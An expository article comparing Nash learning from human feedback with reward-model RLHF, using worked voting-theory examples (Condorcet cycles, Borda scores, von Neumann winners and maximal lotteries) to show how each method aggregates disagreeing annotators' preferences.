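# Nash learning from human feedback and the von Neumann winner as an alignment target

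## Pairwise preferences, reward models and the game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The more familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses such judgements to give each answer a numerical score, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. NLHF replaces the score with a game between two models, in which each earns a point whenever people prefer its answer to the other's. It looks for the game's equilibrium, which is a way of answering, possibly random, that no rival beats on average. Researchers call this equilibrium a von Neumann winner, after John von Neumann, whose minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery.

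The choice between RLHF and NLHF is partly an engineering matter. But people disagree about what a good answer is, and any method that trains one model on many people's judgements has to resolve that disagreement. RLHF and NLHF resolve it differently, as an example with 100 people and three possible answers shows.

### Comparing two answers

A language model responds to a prompt with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Fine-tuning changes the model's *policy*, usually written π, which is its probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

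In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which someone has to supply. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023), this is difficult because success in an open-ended task is hard to define formally, and a system that maximises a poor measure of it may collect the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Comparisons avoid part of the difficulty, since someone who can't define a good summary can often tell which of two summaries is better. The survey traces the modern form of this idea to two 2011 papers that independently introduced it as preference-based reinforcement learning; the name RLHF came later.

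In the usual procedure an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, *y* and *z*, and marks the better one. The basic quantity is the *preference probability*

$$P(y \succ z) = \text{the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers } y \text{ to } z,$$

for a given prompt. The probabilities for the two orders add up to one, and a response ties with itself, so that $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. The *margin* of *y* over *z* is the preference probability minus one half.

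A preference probability of 0.70 can arise in different ways. Seventy out of a hundred annotators may firmly prefer *y* while thirty firmly prefer *z*, or all hundred may be undecided and choose *y* seven times in ten. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't available to the model that learns from it. Their example is an assistant for college applicants whose customers come mostly from richer families. Most of those customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and the pooled comparisons don't record who was asking. The running example below uses the simplest kind of hidden context, in which annotators have fixed and different opinions.

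### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF turns the comparisons into a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response a single score *r*. The standard assumption linking scores to comparisons is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which makes the preference probability a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

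Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points about 0.88. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers take a set of recorded comparisons, each consisting of a prompt *x*, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and choose the reward that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

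A comparison adds little to this sum when the preferred response already scores well above the rejected one, and a lot when the rejected response scores higher.

With the reward in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

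Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, measures how far the policy has moved from it and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized (some papers use its inverse). *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the name NLHF, mentions two reasons for such a penalty: a model fitted to human judgements is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and the reference policy may already be known to be safe.

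If the policy can take any shape at all, the maximisation has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. As the penalty weight β falls toward zero, the factor for the highest-reward response becomes far larger than the others. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-reward response, except when there is an exact tie.

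Kaufmann and colleagues point out that splitting the work in this way lets developers fit the reward with ordinary supervised learning, test it in isolation, and then use it to train the policy on any amount of unlabelled material. But the approach assumes that a single number per response can reproduce what people prefer.

### A population that goes in a circle

Take one prompt, three possible responses A, B and C, and 100 annotators with the following rankings.

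| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |
| 15 | A | C | B |

Each annotator ranks A, B and C consistently from best to worst. We get the preference probabilities by counting the annotators who hold each preference. The first, third and fourth groups rank A above B, for a total of 30 + 25 + 15 = 70 annotators. The first and second groups, with 60 annotators, rank B above C. The second and third groups, with 55, rank C above A.

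| Probability that the row beats the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| **B** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

So majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered the possibility in the eighteenth century. This population has no *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other response by majority, because each response loses to another. Munos and colleagues give a more symmetrical case with three people and three responses, in which each response beats the next by two to one.

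No reward can reproduce cyclic preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, and the Bradley-Terry model must predict that A beats C more than half the time. The fitting procedure still returns some reward, so we need to ask which one it returns.

### The fitted reward follows the Borda score

The answer is a voting rule. The *Borda score* of a response is its average preference probability against the other responses it meets, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet. If annotators see all pairs equally often, the scores in the example are

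- A: (0.70 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.575
- C: (0.55 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.475
- B: (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.450

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks responses in this order. Their average includes each response's tie with itself, which changes the values to 0.550, 0.483 and 0.467 but not the ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work on alignment and voting theory, note that the central identity behind this result already appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

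The proof takes a few lines. Let *D* be the distribution from which developers draw the responses for comparison, and let every response have its own freely adjustable score. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

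The left side is the Borda score of *y*. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for *y*, which increases with *r*(*y*). Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

The fitted model matches each response's average win probability but may get individual contests wrong. In the example, the fit puts B at 0, C at about 0.07 and A at about 0.34. These scores imply that A beats B with probability 0.58 (in truth 0.70), that A beats C with probability 0.57 (in truth 0.45), and that C beats B with probability 0.52 (in truth 0.40). The averages are correct, at 0.575 for A, 0.475 for C and 0.450 for B, but the model predicts the wrong majority in two of the three contests. Ranking A over B over C would have contradicted only one majority, the narrowest. The fit ranks C above B because C's average is slightly higher.

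A policy that maximises this reward without a penalty always answers A. With a penalty, the policy stays random. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. At β = 1 the optimal policy answers A about 40 per cent of the time, C 31 per cent and B 29 per cent; at β = 0.1 the shares are 91, 6 and 3 per cent. This randomness comes from the reference policy, has little to do with the annotators' disagreement, and disappears as the penalty shrinks to zero.

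The theorem's even-sampling condition matters because Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on which responses the developers happened to compare. In the running example, the same 100 people produce a different winner when asked about different pairs. If eight in ten of the sampled responses are C, with A and B at one in ten each, the average win rates (self-ties included) become 0.48 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.495 for C, so B wins. If eight in ten are A, with B and C at one in ten each, C wins with 0.53.

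Halpern and colleagues note that many deployed systems fit the reward to the majority's choice in each comparison, rather than to the share of annotators who prefer each response. The fitted rewards then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the example, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same fitted reward, which gives training no signal for choosing among them.

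All this assumes an idealised setting with unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can be set independently. A real reward model is a neural network that shares its parameters across all prompts, and its ranking can differ from the Borda order. The theorem is best read as describing the ideal case of reward fitting.

### A game between two policies

NLHF starts from a *preference model* instead, a learned function that takes two responses and predicts $P(y \succ z)$ directly. This function can represent cyclic preferences because its predictions don't have to fit a single scale. But it doesn't assign a score to each response, so it provides nothing to maximise, and a response can be called good only relative to a specified alternative.

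The game supplies the competitor. Extend the preference probability from responses to policies by drawing one response from each:

$$P(p \succ q) = \sum_{y}\sum_{z} p(y)\,q(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

Two players each choose a policy, *p* and *q*. The first player's payoff is $P(p \succ q)$ and the second player's is $P(q \succ p) = 1 - P(p \succ q)$. The payoffs always add up to one, so this is a *constant-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy that always gives the same response is a *pure strategy*, and one that randomises is a *mixed strategy*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own policy.

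The example has no equilibrium in pure strategies. A player who commits to A loses to C by 55 to 45, one who commits to B loses to A by 70 to 30, and one who commits to C loses to B by 60 to 40. The player who commits first can therefore guarantee at most 0.45, by choosing A, and the player who moves second can always secure at least 0.55. If the second player settles on C, the first does better by switching to B, the second then does better by switching to A, and so on around the cycle.

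Mixed strategies remove the advantage of moving second. Von Neumann's *minimax theorem*, applied to this game, states that

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\, P(p \succ q) \;=\; \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\, P(p \succ q).$$

On the left, the first player commits to a mixed policy *p* and the second chooses the best response to it. On the right, the second player commits first, to *q*. The second player can copy any *p* and hold the first to one half, so the left side is at most one half. The right side is at least one half because the first player can likewise copy any *q*. The theorem says the two sides are equal, so both are one half. Therefore, whatever the preferences are, some policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

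That policy is the *von Neumann winner*:

$$p^{*} \in \arg\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\, P(p \succ q).$$

If both players adopt the von Neumann winner, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) gave it that name in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, while working on search engines. A search engine can show a user a blend of two rankings of documents and observe which ranking's results the user prefers, but it gets no absolute grade for either. Most earlier work on such problems assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues objected that this assumption regularly fails in practice, and proposed the randomised policy as a target that needs no assumption about the preferences. Halpern and colleagues recount that, in voting theory, Kreweras had introduced the same solution long before and Fishburn had developed it systematically. Munos and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning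 language models.

The payoff in NLHF is an average over prompts. If the policy can treat each prompt separately, the game splits into one small game per prompt, and the von Neumann winner is the policy that solves each of them. Dudík and colleagues also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed class of policies. They treat each whole policy as a single move in a much larger game, and the winner is a probability distribution over policies.

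### Solving the example

When three responses A, B and C form a cycle, the von Neumann winner is a mixture of them with weights *a*, *b* and *c*. No response can beat this mixture with probability above one half. The mixture beats itself with probability exactly one half, which is the weighted average of the probabilities that A, B and C beat it. Since none of those probabilities exceeds one half, each response with a positive weight must beat the mixture with probability exactly one half.

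The margins are 0.20 for A over B, 0.10 for B over C and 0.05 for C over A. Response A gains 0.20 whenever it meets B and loses 0.05 whenever it meets C, so A breaks even when 0.20*b* = 0.05*c*. In the same way, B breaks even when 0.10*c* = 0.20*a*, and C when 0.05*a* = 0.10*b*. Together these conditions give

$$a : b : c \;=\; 0.10 : 0.05 : 0.20,$$

or A 2/7, B 1/7 and C 4/7. The general rule for a three-way cycle is that each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A check against the table of preference probabilities confirms the result:

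- A against the mixture: (2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.45) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.50
- B against the mixture: (2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.60) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.50
- C against the mixture: (2 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.50) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.50

C gets more than half of the probability, although it is only second by Borda score, because it is the only response that beats A. A beats B by a wide margin, so a rival that always answers A wins often when the mixture produces B. C beats A only narrowly, so the mixture needs a lot of C and little of B to bring A's win rate down to one half. C's weight therefore depends on how strongly A beats B.

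The solution is unique here. Any mixture that omits one of the three responses loses to some rival. If it contains two responses, one of them beats the other, and a rival that always gives the stronger one wins more than half the time. If it contains only one, the response before it in the cycle beats it. Uniqueness is also typical in general. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that the populations with more than one maximal lottery form a negligible set, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that an odd number of voters with strict rankings always yields exactly one.

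The exceptions come from exact ties. If five of the 25 annotators who rank C over A over B swap their top two, A and C split the population 50–50 and the other two contests stay as they were. Every mixture of A and C that gives A at least a third of the probability is then a von Neumann winner. If a sixth annotator swaps as well, A beats C by 51 to 49 and becomes a Condorcet winner, and always answering A is the only von Neumann winner. Whenever a response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on that response. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* gives a case with 900 voters in which 600 rank one alternative first and the other 300 rank it last. The maximal lottery picks that alternative with certainty, so the randomness in the target comes from cycles among majorities rather than from disagreement as such.

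The simple formula does not work for more than three responses, but solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, gives the mixture for any finite list. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so NLHF approaches the equilibrium by *self-play*, training a policy against opponents made from its current or earlier versions. It usually also applies a KL penalty to both players, which shifts the equilibrium toward the reference policy.

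### Measuring the distance from the target

A policy that falls short of the von Neumann winner has some rival that beats it. *Exploitability* measures by how much. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as one half minus the policy's worst win rate. Without the KL terms that they include, this reads

$$\text{exploitability}(p) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \min_{q} P(p \succ q) \;=\; \max_{q} P(q \succ p) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

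It is zero for a von Neumann winner and positive for every other policy. Computing it only requires checking rival policies that always give the same response, because a randomising policy's win rate is an average of their win rates and cannot exceed the highest one.

| Policy | Best rival | Rival's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Always C | B | 0.60 | 0.10 |
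| Always B | A | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| One third each | A | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 | any | 0.50 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that an even split is as exploitable as always answering A, so mixing helps only when the weights fit the margins.

In this population, the policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers A, and it wins 45 per cent of comparisons against its most damaging rival. The von Neumann winner is a mixed policy that wins exactly 50 per cent against every rival, so it ties with always answering A in a direct contest and does five percentage points better in the worst case. Always answering A does better against some other rivals, winning 70 per cent against B and 55 per cent against a policy that chooses evenly among the three responses. Maximising the fitted reward gives the response that does best against an average opponent, drawn from whatever responses the developers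 compared, while solving the game gives the policy that does best against the worst opponent.

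## The case for the von Neumann winner

Proponents of NLHF argue that when people disagree, training should target the policy that no other policy can beat. Most of their arguments come from voting theory, where the idea is about sixty years old.

### From voting theory to language models

Kreweras published the idea in 1965 and Fishburn developed it in 1984. Other researchers rediscovered it under different names, as Halpern and colleagues recount. Dudík and colleagues named it the von Neumann winner in 2015 while studying dueling bandits, which are learning problems where the learner tries two options at a time and observes only which one wins.

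*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) brought the von Neumann winner into the theory of RLHF. In its setting, people compare whole sequences of actions. If no reward reproduces those comparisons, there is no optimal policy in the usual sense, so the paper uses the von Neumann winner instead. It also shows that finding this winner reduces to solving a game between two learners who each maximise an ordinary reward. Later that year, Munos and colleagues proposed the same target for language models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training by having a single policy produce several responses and rewarding each with its average win rate against the others.

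For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty, the NLHF target is the maximal lottery of voting theory, so theorems about maximal lotteries apply to it directly. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove this identity for populations in which some people are indifferent. Voting theorists define the payoff as the share of people who prefer *y* to *z* minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. Write $P(y \sim z)$ for the share who are indifferent, and let $P(y \succ z)$ count only strict preferences for the moment. Since the three shares add up to one,

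$$P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y) \;=\; 2\Big[P(y \succ z) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(y \sim z)\Big] - 1.$$

Doubling every payoff and subtracting a constant doesn't change which strategies are best. A game in which each tie counts as half a win therefore has the maximal lottery as its solution.

Preference datasets usually record only which response an annotator chose, not ties. If indifferent annotators choose at random, the recorded choices already count ties as half, and training on them still leads to the maximal lottery. But indifferent annotators may not choose at random. Suppose 30 annotators prefer *y*, 40 prefer *z* and 30 don't care. With random choices, *z* wins by 55 to 45. If the 30 all pick the longer response and that happens to be *y*, then *y* wins by 60 to 40. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend showing the two responses in random order, which corrects for a habit of picking the first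 response but not the longer one.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on what people are like

The simplest argument for the von Neumann winner is that it is the only kind of policy a developer can deploy without critics being able to name another whose answers people prefer more often than not. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists whatever people prefer.

Proponents can add that the guarantee requires no loss of reward when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, which is the case RLHF was designed for. In that case, the response with the highest reward beats every other response more than half the time, so the von Neumann winner always gives that response, as does the policy that maximises the reward without a penalty. The two targets differ only when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong or when something restricts the choice of policy.

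The von Neumann winner is guaranteed not to lose to any rival policy, but it isn't guaranteed to beat a poor one. In the running example, a policy that always answers B loses to one that always answers A by 70 to 30, yet it wins half of its comparisons with the von Neumann winner.

### Respecting majorities

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should give the answer that most people rank first, if there is one. They show that a fitted reward can favour a different answer, using an example in which five people choose a favourite colour. Three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue.

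| Colour | Wins against the other two colours | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 against green, 2 against blue | 0.70 |
| Blue | 3 against red, 3 against green | 0.60 |
| Green | 2 against blue, 0 against red | 0.20 |

Three people in five rank blue first, so blue beats each of the other colours and is the Condorcet winner. The von Neumann winner therefore always answers blue. But red has the higher Borda score, because nobody ranks it last, and a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks red first.

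Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from such a population. The RLHF copy answered red almost every time, while the copy trained with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method answered blue almost every time. When the researchers removed green, which nobody ranks first, both copies answered blue, so including green had reversed the RLHF copy's choice between red and blue.

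The von Neumann winner is more robust to such additions. The current policy remains the winner unless the new response beats it. Green loses to blue by three to two, so adding green changes nothing. Removing a response that the policy never gives also leaves the policy unbeaten.

This protection doesn't cover responses that the policy does give. If we remove B from the running example, C still beats A by 55 to 45, so the von Neumann winner always answers C. The probability of A falls from 2/7 to zero, although nobody's preference between A and C has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour test doesn't show this behaviour because its population has a Condorcet winner.

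Condorcet winners may not exist when there are many possible responses. The *Smith set* extends the idea to such cases. It is the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it by majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the French Revolution. Perhaps no summary beats all the others, but a group of good summaries may each beat every summary outside the group.

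A von Neumann winner never gives a response from outside the Smith set. Suppose a policy *p* gives an outside response with some probability ε and a response from the set otherwise. Let *q* be *p* with the outside responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. When *q* meets *p*, it faces a copy of itself with probability 1 − ε and wins half of those contests. With probability ε it faces an outside response, which every member of the Smith set beats more than half the time. So *q* beats *p* more than half the time overall, and *p* is not a von Neumann winner. If *p* gives only outside responses, any member of the set beats it.

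How much this property excludes depends on the size of the Smith set. The set contains only blue in the colour example, but it contains all three responses in the running example, so the property excludes nothing there. A long cycle can bring many varied responses into the set, including some that lose badly to others in it.

### When the policy mixes

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, examine when the equilibrium is random. Assuming that no two different responses split the population exactly in half, they prove that the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that the equilibrium is then unique. Duersch and colleagues had established the equivalence for symmetric zero-sum games in general in 2012, but the proof of uniqueness is new.

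Suppose always answering *y* is an equilibrium strategy. Then no response beats *y* more than half the time, and since no two different responses tie, *y* beats every other response and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, suppose *y* is the Condorcet winner, and consider a policy that sometimes gives other responses. Against a policy that always answers *y*, it ties when it produces *y* and loses more often than not when it produces anything else. It therefore loses overall, so always answering *y* is the only unbeaten policy.

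The von Neumann winner can be a policy that always gives the same response, even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second by 51 to 49, the second beats the third by 51 to 49, and the third beats the first by 54 to 46. The fourth beats the first, second and third with 53, 52 and 51 per cent respectively. The von Neumann winner therefore always gives the fourth response, although no reward can reproduce these majorities.

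Liu and colleagues also prove, again assuming no ties, that some reward ranks responses as majorities do whenever majority preferences contain no cycle. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model may not find that reward. In the colour example, majorities prefer blue to red, red to green and blue to green. A reward that ranks blue first, red second and green third would match all three preferences, but the fitted reward puts red first.

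Liu and colleagues value mixing because it prevents the model from collapsing to a single response and so preserves minority preferences. They expect mixing to be common because they expect Condorcet winners to be rare when there are many responses. But the theorem guarantees only a little diversity. A mixed equilibrium without ties uses at least three responses, since with two the stronger one would win, but it may use only three even if thousands are acceptable. If one response beats each of the others by just 51 to 49, it gets all the probability.

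Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested mixing with three voters whose preferences form a symmetric cycle. The self-play copy of Gemma chose each colour about a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, while the RLHF copy settled on green. Two training choices weaken the self-play result as evidence, because they favour an even split whether or not the model is learning the equilibrium. The researchers added a bonus for randomness to keep the model exploring, and they made a tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colours. An uneven cycle like the running example, where the equilibrium is 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, would have been a better test.

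### Axioms that single it out

Voting theorists often judge rules by listing the properties a rule ought to have and asking which rules have them all. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig used this approach to show that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule returning lotteries that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency.

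Population-consistency concerns merging groups of people. If a rule chooses the same lottery for two separate populations, it must also choose that lottery for the two combined. Suppose a developer collects comparisons from the running example's 100 annotators and from 200 annotators at a second site, with these results:

| Contest | First site (100) | Second site (200) | Combined (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
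| A against B | 70 to 30 | 120 to 80 | 190 to 110 |
| B against C | 60 to 40 | 110 to 90 | 170 to 130 |
| C against A | 55 to 45 | 105 to 95 | 160 to 140 |

The majorities at the second site are narrower, but the margins have the same proportions, so both sites yield the mixture A 2/7, B 1/7 and C 4/7, as does the combined population. The same holds for any two groups that share a winner, because a policy's win rate in the combined population is a weighted average of its win rates in the two groups. A policy that no rival beats in either group is therefore unbeaten in the combined population.

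The axiom applies only when the two groups agree on a lottery. Suppose instead that 51 of 100 annotators at one site rank A first, C second and B third, 51 of 100 at another rank B first, C second and A third, and everyone else ranks C first. The von Neumann winner is A at the first site and B at the second, but it is C in the combined population, where C beats both A and B by 149 to 51.

Composition-consistency concerns groups of similar responses. Suppose we replace C with two versions that every annotator ranks next to each other, and 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the first. Composition-consistency requires that A and B keep their probabilities and that the two versions divide C's 4/7 as the rule would if they were the only choices. The maximal lottery gives the whole 4/7 to the first version. Borda scores are population-consistent because they are averages, but they are not composition-consistent.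 The Borda winner changed from A to B when eight in ten of the compared responses were C, and eight near-identical versions of C would have the same effect.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig also found that no rule can satisfy both axioms without randomising. Anyone who wants both therefore has to accept a target that sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give more weight to a later theorem by Brandl and Brandt (2020), which concerns Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that with three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it does not simply adopt one person's ranking, and its comparison of two alternatives depends only on how people compare those two. Brandl and Brandt apply similar conditions to preferences over lotteries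 and find that exactly one method satisfies them. That method ranks the maximal lottery highest.

The method avoids Arrow's conclusion by giving up on a consistent ranking. In the running example, the collective preference still puts A over B, B over C and C over A. Its comparison of A with C doesn't depend on B, so it meets the third condition, even though removing B changes the probabilities of A and C in the best lottery. The theorem also restricts how individuals compare lotteries. In Brandl and Brandt's setting, a person's ranking of the alternatives fully determines which lotteries they prefer, so how much more they like their first choice than their second makes no difference.

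### Small changes in the population

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward maximiser does. Their example has three responses and three types of annotator. Each type has one firm preference and otherwise chooses at random. Type 1 prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$, so their combined preferences form a cycle.

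The following table gives the results for 300 annotators when the types are equally common and when they are slightly uneven.

| Annotators of types 1, 2 and 3 | Borda scores of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Reward maximiser | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 101, 101 | 0.5025, 0.4975, 0.5000 | always $y_1$ | 33.7%, 33.7%, 32.7% |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.5000, 0.5000, 0.5000 | three-way tie | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
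| 102, 99, 99 | 0.4975, 0.5025, 0.5000 | always $y_2$ | 33.0%, 33.0%, 34.0% |

Between the first row and the last, four annotators in 300 change type. The reward maximiser switches completely from $y_1$ to $y_2$, while no probability in the von Neumann winner moves by more than about 1.3 percentage points. If a developer draws a slightly different sample of annotators, the von Neumann winner stays nearly the same.

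The equilibrium splits its probability almost evenly in this example, but it doesn't give each type of annotator a share of its preferred answers. By the rule for three-way cycles, the weight of $y_3$ is proportional to the margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Only type 1 prefers one of those two to the other, so the number of type 1 annotators determines the weight of $y_3$, which type 1 doesn't care about. When type 1 grows from 98 to 102, the response it favours, $y_2$, becomes slightly less likely. This contradicts Munos and colleagues' suggestion that the near-even split suits this population because each type prefers one of the responses.

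The smooth change also depends on every majority keeping its direction. In the running example, A becomes the Condorcet winner once six of the 25 annotators who rank C over A over B swap their top two. After four swaps, the von Neumann winner still answers A only 32 per cent of the time, B 3 per cent and C 65 per cent. After six, it jumps to answering A every time. The policy that maximises the fitted reward is stable here, since it answers A throughout. Keeping the old mixture after the jump does a developer little harm, because it loses to A by only 51.3 to 48.7.

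### Which comparisons the developer collects

Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model largely avoids the fitted reward's dependence on which responses the developer compared. Developers train a preference model by choosing the function $\hat P$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat P(y^+ \succ y^-)\big],$$

an average over the recorded comparisons. If the function can take any shape, the best prediction for each pair is the true share of people who prefer one response to the other. How often the pair appears in the data makes no difference, provided that it appears at all.

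Suppose again that eight in ten sampled responses in the running example are C, one in ten is A and one in ten is B. Among 10,000 random pairs, about 1,600 compare A with C, 1,600 compare B with C and 200 compare A with B. The rest compare a response with itself. This imbalance changes the Borda winner from A to B, and more data would not correct it. It doesn't change the probabilities the preference model is trained to estimate, but it makes the estimate for A against B less precise, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points compared with about 1 for the other two pairs. If the model estimates A's probability of beating B as 0.73 instead of 0.70, C's weight in the equilibrium rises from 57 to 61 per cent.

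Munos and colleagues see a practical advantage in this for developers who repeatedly train a policy and collect comparisons of its new responses. Because the new responses have a different distribution, developers have to completely relearn a reward model from the previous round, but they can keep using a preference model while adding the new data.

They also acknowledge that the argument is exact only for an ideal model with unlimited data. A real preference model has to generalise to pairs of responses it has never seen. The equilibrium has to withstand every possible rival policy, including those whose responses are rare in the data, so an error about one of them can change the solution.

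### Reward and preference can differ even when Bradley-Terry holds

Most of these arguments rely on preferences that no reward function can reproduce. Munos and colleagues also give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the two objectives still disagree. Three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, have rewards of 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). So $y_2$ beats $y_1$ with probability 9/10 and $y_3$ with probability 9/11, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ with probability 2/3. Both objectives choose $y_2$ if every policy is available, so they disagree only when the set of policies is restricted.

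Now suppose that the policy must give $y_1$ exactly twice as often as $y_2$. At one extreme, it answers $y_1$ two thirds of the time and $y_2$ one third. At the other extreme, it always answers $y_3$. The expected reward of the mixture is (log 9)/3, or about 0.73, which is higher than the 0.69 for $y_3$. But people prefer $y_3$ to the mixture slightly more often than not:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} \;=\; \tfrac{50}{99} \;\approx\; 0.505.$$

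The objectives differ because a win rate cannot exceed 1, while rewards have no upper limit. Measured from $y_1$, the reward of $y_2$ is more than three times that of $y_3$, but their win rates against $y_1$ are 0.90 and 0.67. Maximising expected reward therefore gives more credit for an occasional excellent answer than maximising the win rate does.

A rule that fixes the ratio of two responses is artificial, but Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty can have a similar effect by keeping the policy close to the reference policy's proportions. Since developers normally use such a penalty, RLHF and NLHF can produce different policies even for a population that fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. They go further and say that maximising the reward may disagree with "any reasonable notion of preference optimization". The example supports a narrower claim, since it depends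 on restricting the policy and the preferred policy wins by only one percentage point.

Restricting the available policies can create a cycle even when the responses have a clear order. In another of their examples, the responses are the numbers from 1 to 9 and people always prefer the higher number. One policy chooses evenly among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A developer who has to choose among these three policies faces a Condorcet cycle, and the von Neumann winner uses each of them a third of the time. If the developer can train any policy, the cycle no longer matters, because always answering 9 beats all three.

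## The case for a learned reward, and how often preferences form cycles

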